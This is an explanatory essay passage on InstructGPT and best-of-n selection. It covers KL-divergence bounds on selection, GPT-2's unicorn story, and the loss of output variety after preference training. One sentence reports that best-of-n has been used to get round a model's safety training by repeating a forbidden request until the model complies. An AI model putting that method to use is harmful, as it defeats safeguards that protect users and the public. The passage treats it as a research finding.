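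Ouyang and colleagues also printed examples, and they chose them more strictly than OpenAI had in 2019. They picked prompts to illustrate particular behaviors but did not cherry-pick the outputs. In one example, the user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more suggestions for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. In another, the user asks what a list in a short program is for, and GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. The researchers noted that GPT-3 answers this question correctly about half the time, so someone free to rerun the prompt could soon have shown a correct answer.

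InstructGPT did not completely solve the problem. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories and attributed them to unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues counted this as a mistake because the model had gone along with a false premise. The unicorn prompt also has a false premise, but going along with that one was the right response. A person can usually tell a joke or a piece of fiction from a confused question, but the wording of the prompt doesn't always make clear which it is.

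The training also aimed at something slightly different from the user's intent, because the labelers had not written most of the prompts and could only infer what the customers meant. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group of labelers working under OpenAI's instructions, not with human values in general.

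### What the person who chose the story supplied

GPT-2 had no reward model, but a person looked through its output for the unicorn story and could recognize what OpenAI wanted. If OpenAI generated ten stories and kept the best, it used what researchers now call best-of-n, which means generating n completions, ranking them, and returning the top one. In that case, the model only produced ten likely texts, and the story matched OpenAI's intent because a person chose it for that.

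Researchers later automated the choice. With a reward model like the one Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's comparisons of summaries, a program can score all n completions and return the highest-scoring one without anyone reading the rest. The language model itself stays the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a simple and popular method that in several studies did better than reinforcement learning for the same amount of change to the model's output.

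To measure that change, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines it for two distributions P and Q as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the model produces text x in a single run, and P(x) is the probability that the whole procedure, including the choice, produces x. The divergence is zero if choosing doesn't change these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

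For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple upper bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 10, this is 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.40 nats. The formula comes from how selection changes the probability of texts of different quality. Let u be the share of the model's output that the chooser would rank below a certain text. The chooser picks that text only if the other n − 1 draws are all worse, which has probability u^(n−1), and the text could be any of the n draws. Selection therefore multiplies the text's probability by about n × u^(n−1).

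| Share of GPT-2's stories that are worse | Effect of choosing the best of ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 times less probable |
| 77% | about as probable as before |
| 90% | 3.9 times as probable |
| 99% | 9.1 times as probable |
| Nearly 100% | 10 times as probable |

The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning stories. An average of 1.40 nats corresponds to a factor of about four, so OpenAI's procedure is about four times as likely as a single run to produce a typical winner. The factor cannot exceed ten for any text.

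Several earlier papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simple counterexample is a model with two equally probable outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good output certain, which is a change of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to produce the same text twice in n tries. This is true of stories of several hundred tokens drawn at random, so 1.40 nats is a good figure for the unicorn story. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) still uses the bound to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for drifting from its original output.

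If OpenAI instead stopped at the first acceptable story, each acceptable story became 1/p times as probable, where p is the share of stories that are acceptable. The divergence is then log(1/p), which is 2.30 nats for p = 10%.

Either figure is tiny compared with the amount of chance in the text. At the perplexity that Holtzman and colleagues measured for k = 40, each token carries about 1.9 nats on average. Choosing the best of ten stories therefore added less information than the random draw of one typical token. GPT-2 wrote the story in every ordinary sense, and the person who chose it had only a small influence on the outcome.

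Picking the best completion changes the output only slightly, but it can matter a lot because the change is entirely toward what the chooser cares about. Beirami and colleagues showed that, by the chooser's own ranking, the best of n completions beats a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 91% for ten completions. Ouyang and colleagues needed tens of thousands of prompts and a team of labelers to reach similar preference rates, although they were comparing different models on many tasks, and the 91% applies only to one chooser's taste.

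Choosing among samples can't supply text that the model almost never writes. With 25 samples, the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the model's usual outputs is at most 2.26 nats, and the Kennedy speech that OpenAI picked from 25 still turned into an article. Selection also works the same way whoever's intent the chooser represents. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n to get around a model's safety training by repeating a forbidden request until the model complies.

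Developers can also train a model on selected responses. Meta did this with Llama 2, using best-of-n to pick responses and then training the model further on them. After such training, a user gets something closer to a selected response on the first try. OpenAI did not do this with GPT-2, so anyone who typed in the unicorn prompt after its release got an ordinary completion and had to do the choosing again.

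### What instruction training costs in variety

Karpathy suggested that training on people's choices works so well because choosing is easier than writing. Few labelers could write a good haiku about paperclips, but most could pick the best of several. It was also easier to recognize the unicorn story as good than to write it.

He also mentioned a drawback of training models on human feedback, which is that they lose some entropy, meaning that their completions of the same prompt are more alike. He therefore still liked to use a base model when he had several examples of something and wanted more of the same kind. For instance, he had given one a list of seven Pokémon names, and it continued with new ones. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved too far from its starting point, partly to keep it from settling on a single way of answering.

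The drawback has persisted in more recent models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), Peter West and Christopher Potts compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and human preferences. The trained versions chose the number 7 too often when they were supposed to pick at random, and became easy to predict in games like rock-paper-scissors. In creative writing, they tended to produce pleasant but less original texts. The models that Yue and colleagues trained on mathematics also lost some range, though perhaps for a different reason, because that training rewarded correct answers rather than human approval.

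Choosing the best of several samples helps less when the samples vary less. If a model gives one particular answer 90% of the time, ten tries will all produce that answer in about 35% of cases, leaving nothing to choose between. The output of a base model like GPT-2 varies far more, and its ten unicorn stories were almost certainly all different. That variety is inconvenient for a user who wants a good answer straight away, but it suited OpenAI, which had time to read ten stories and needed only one.
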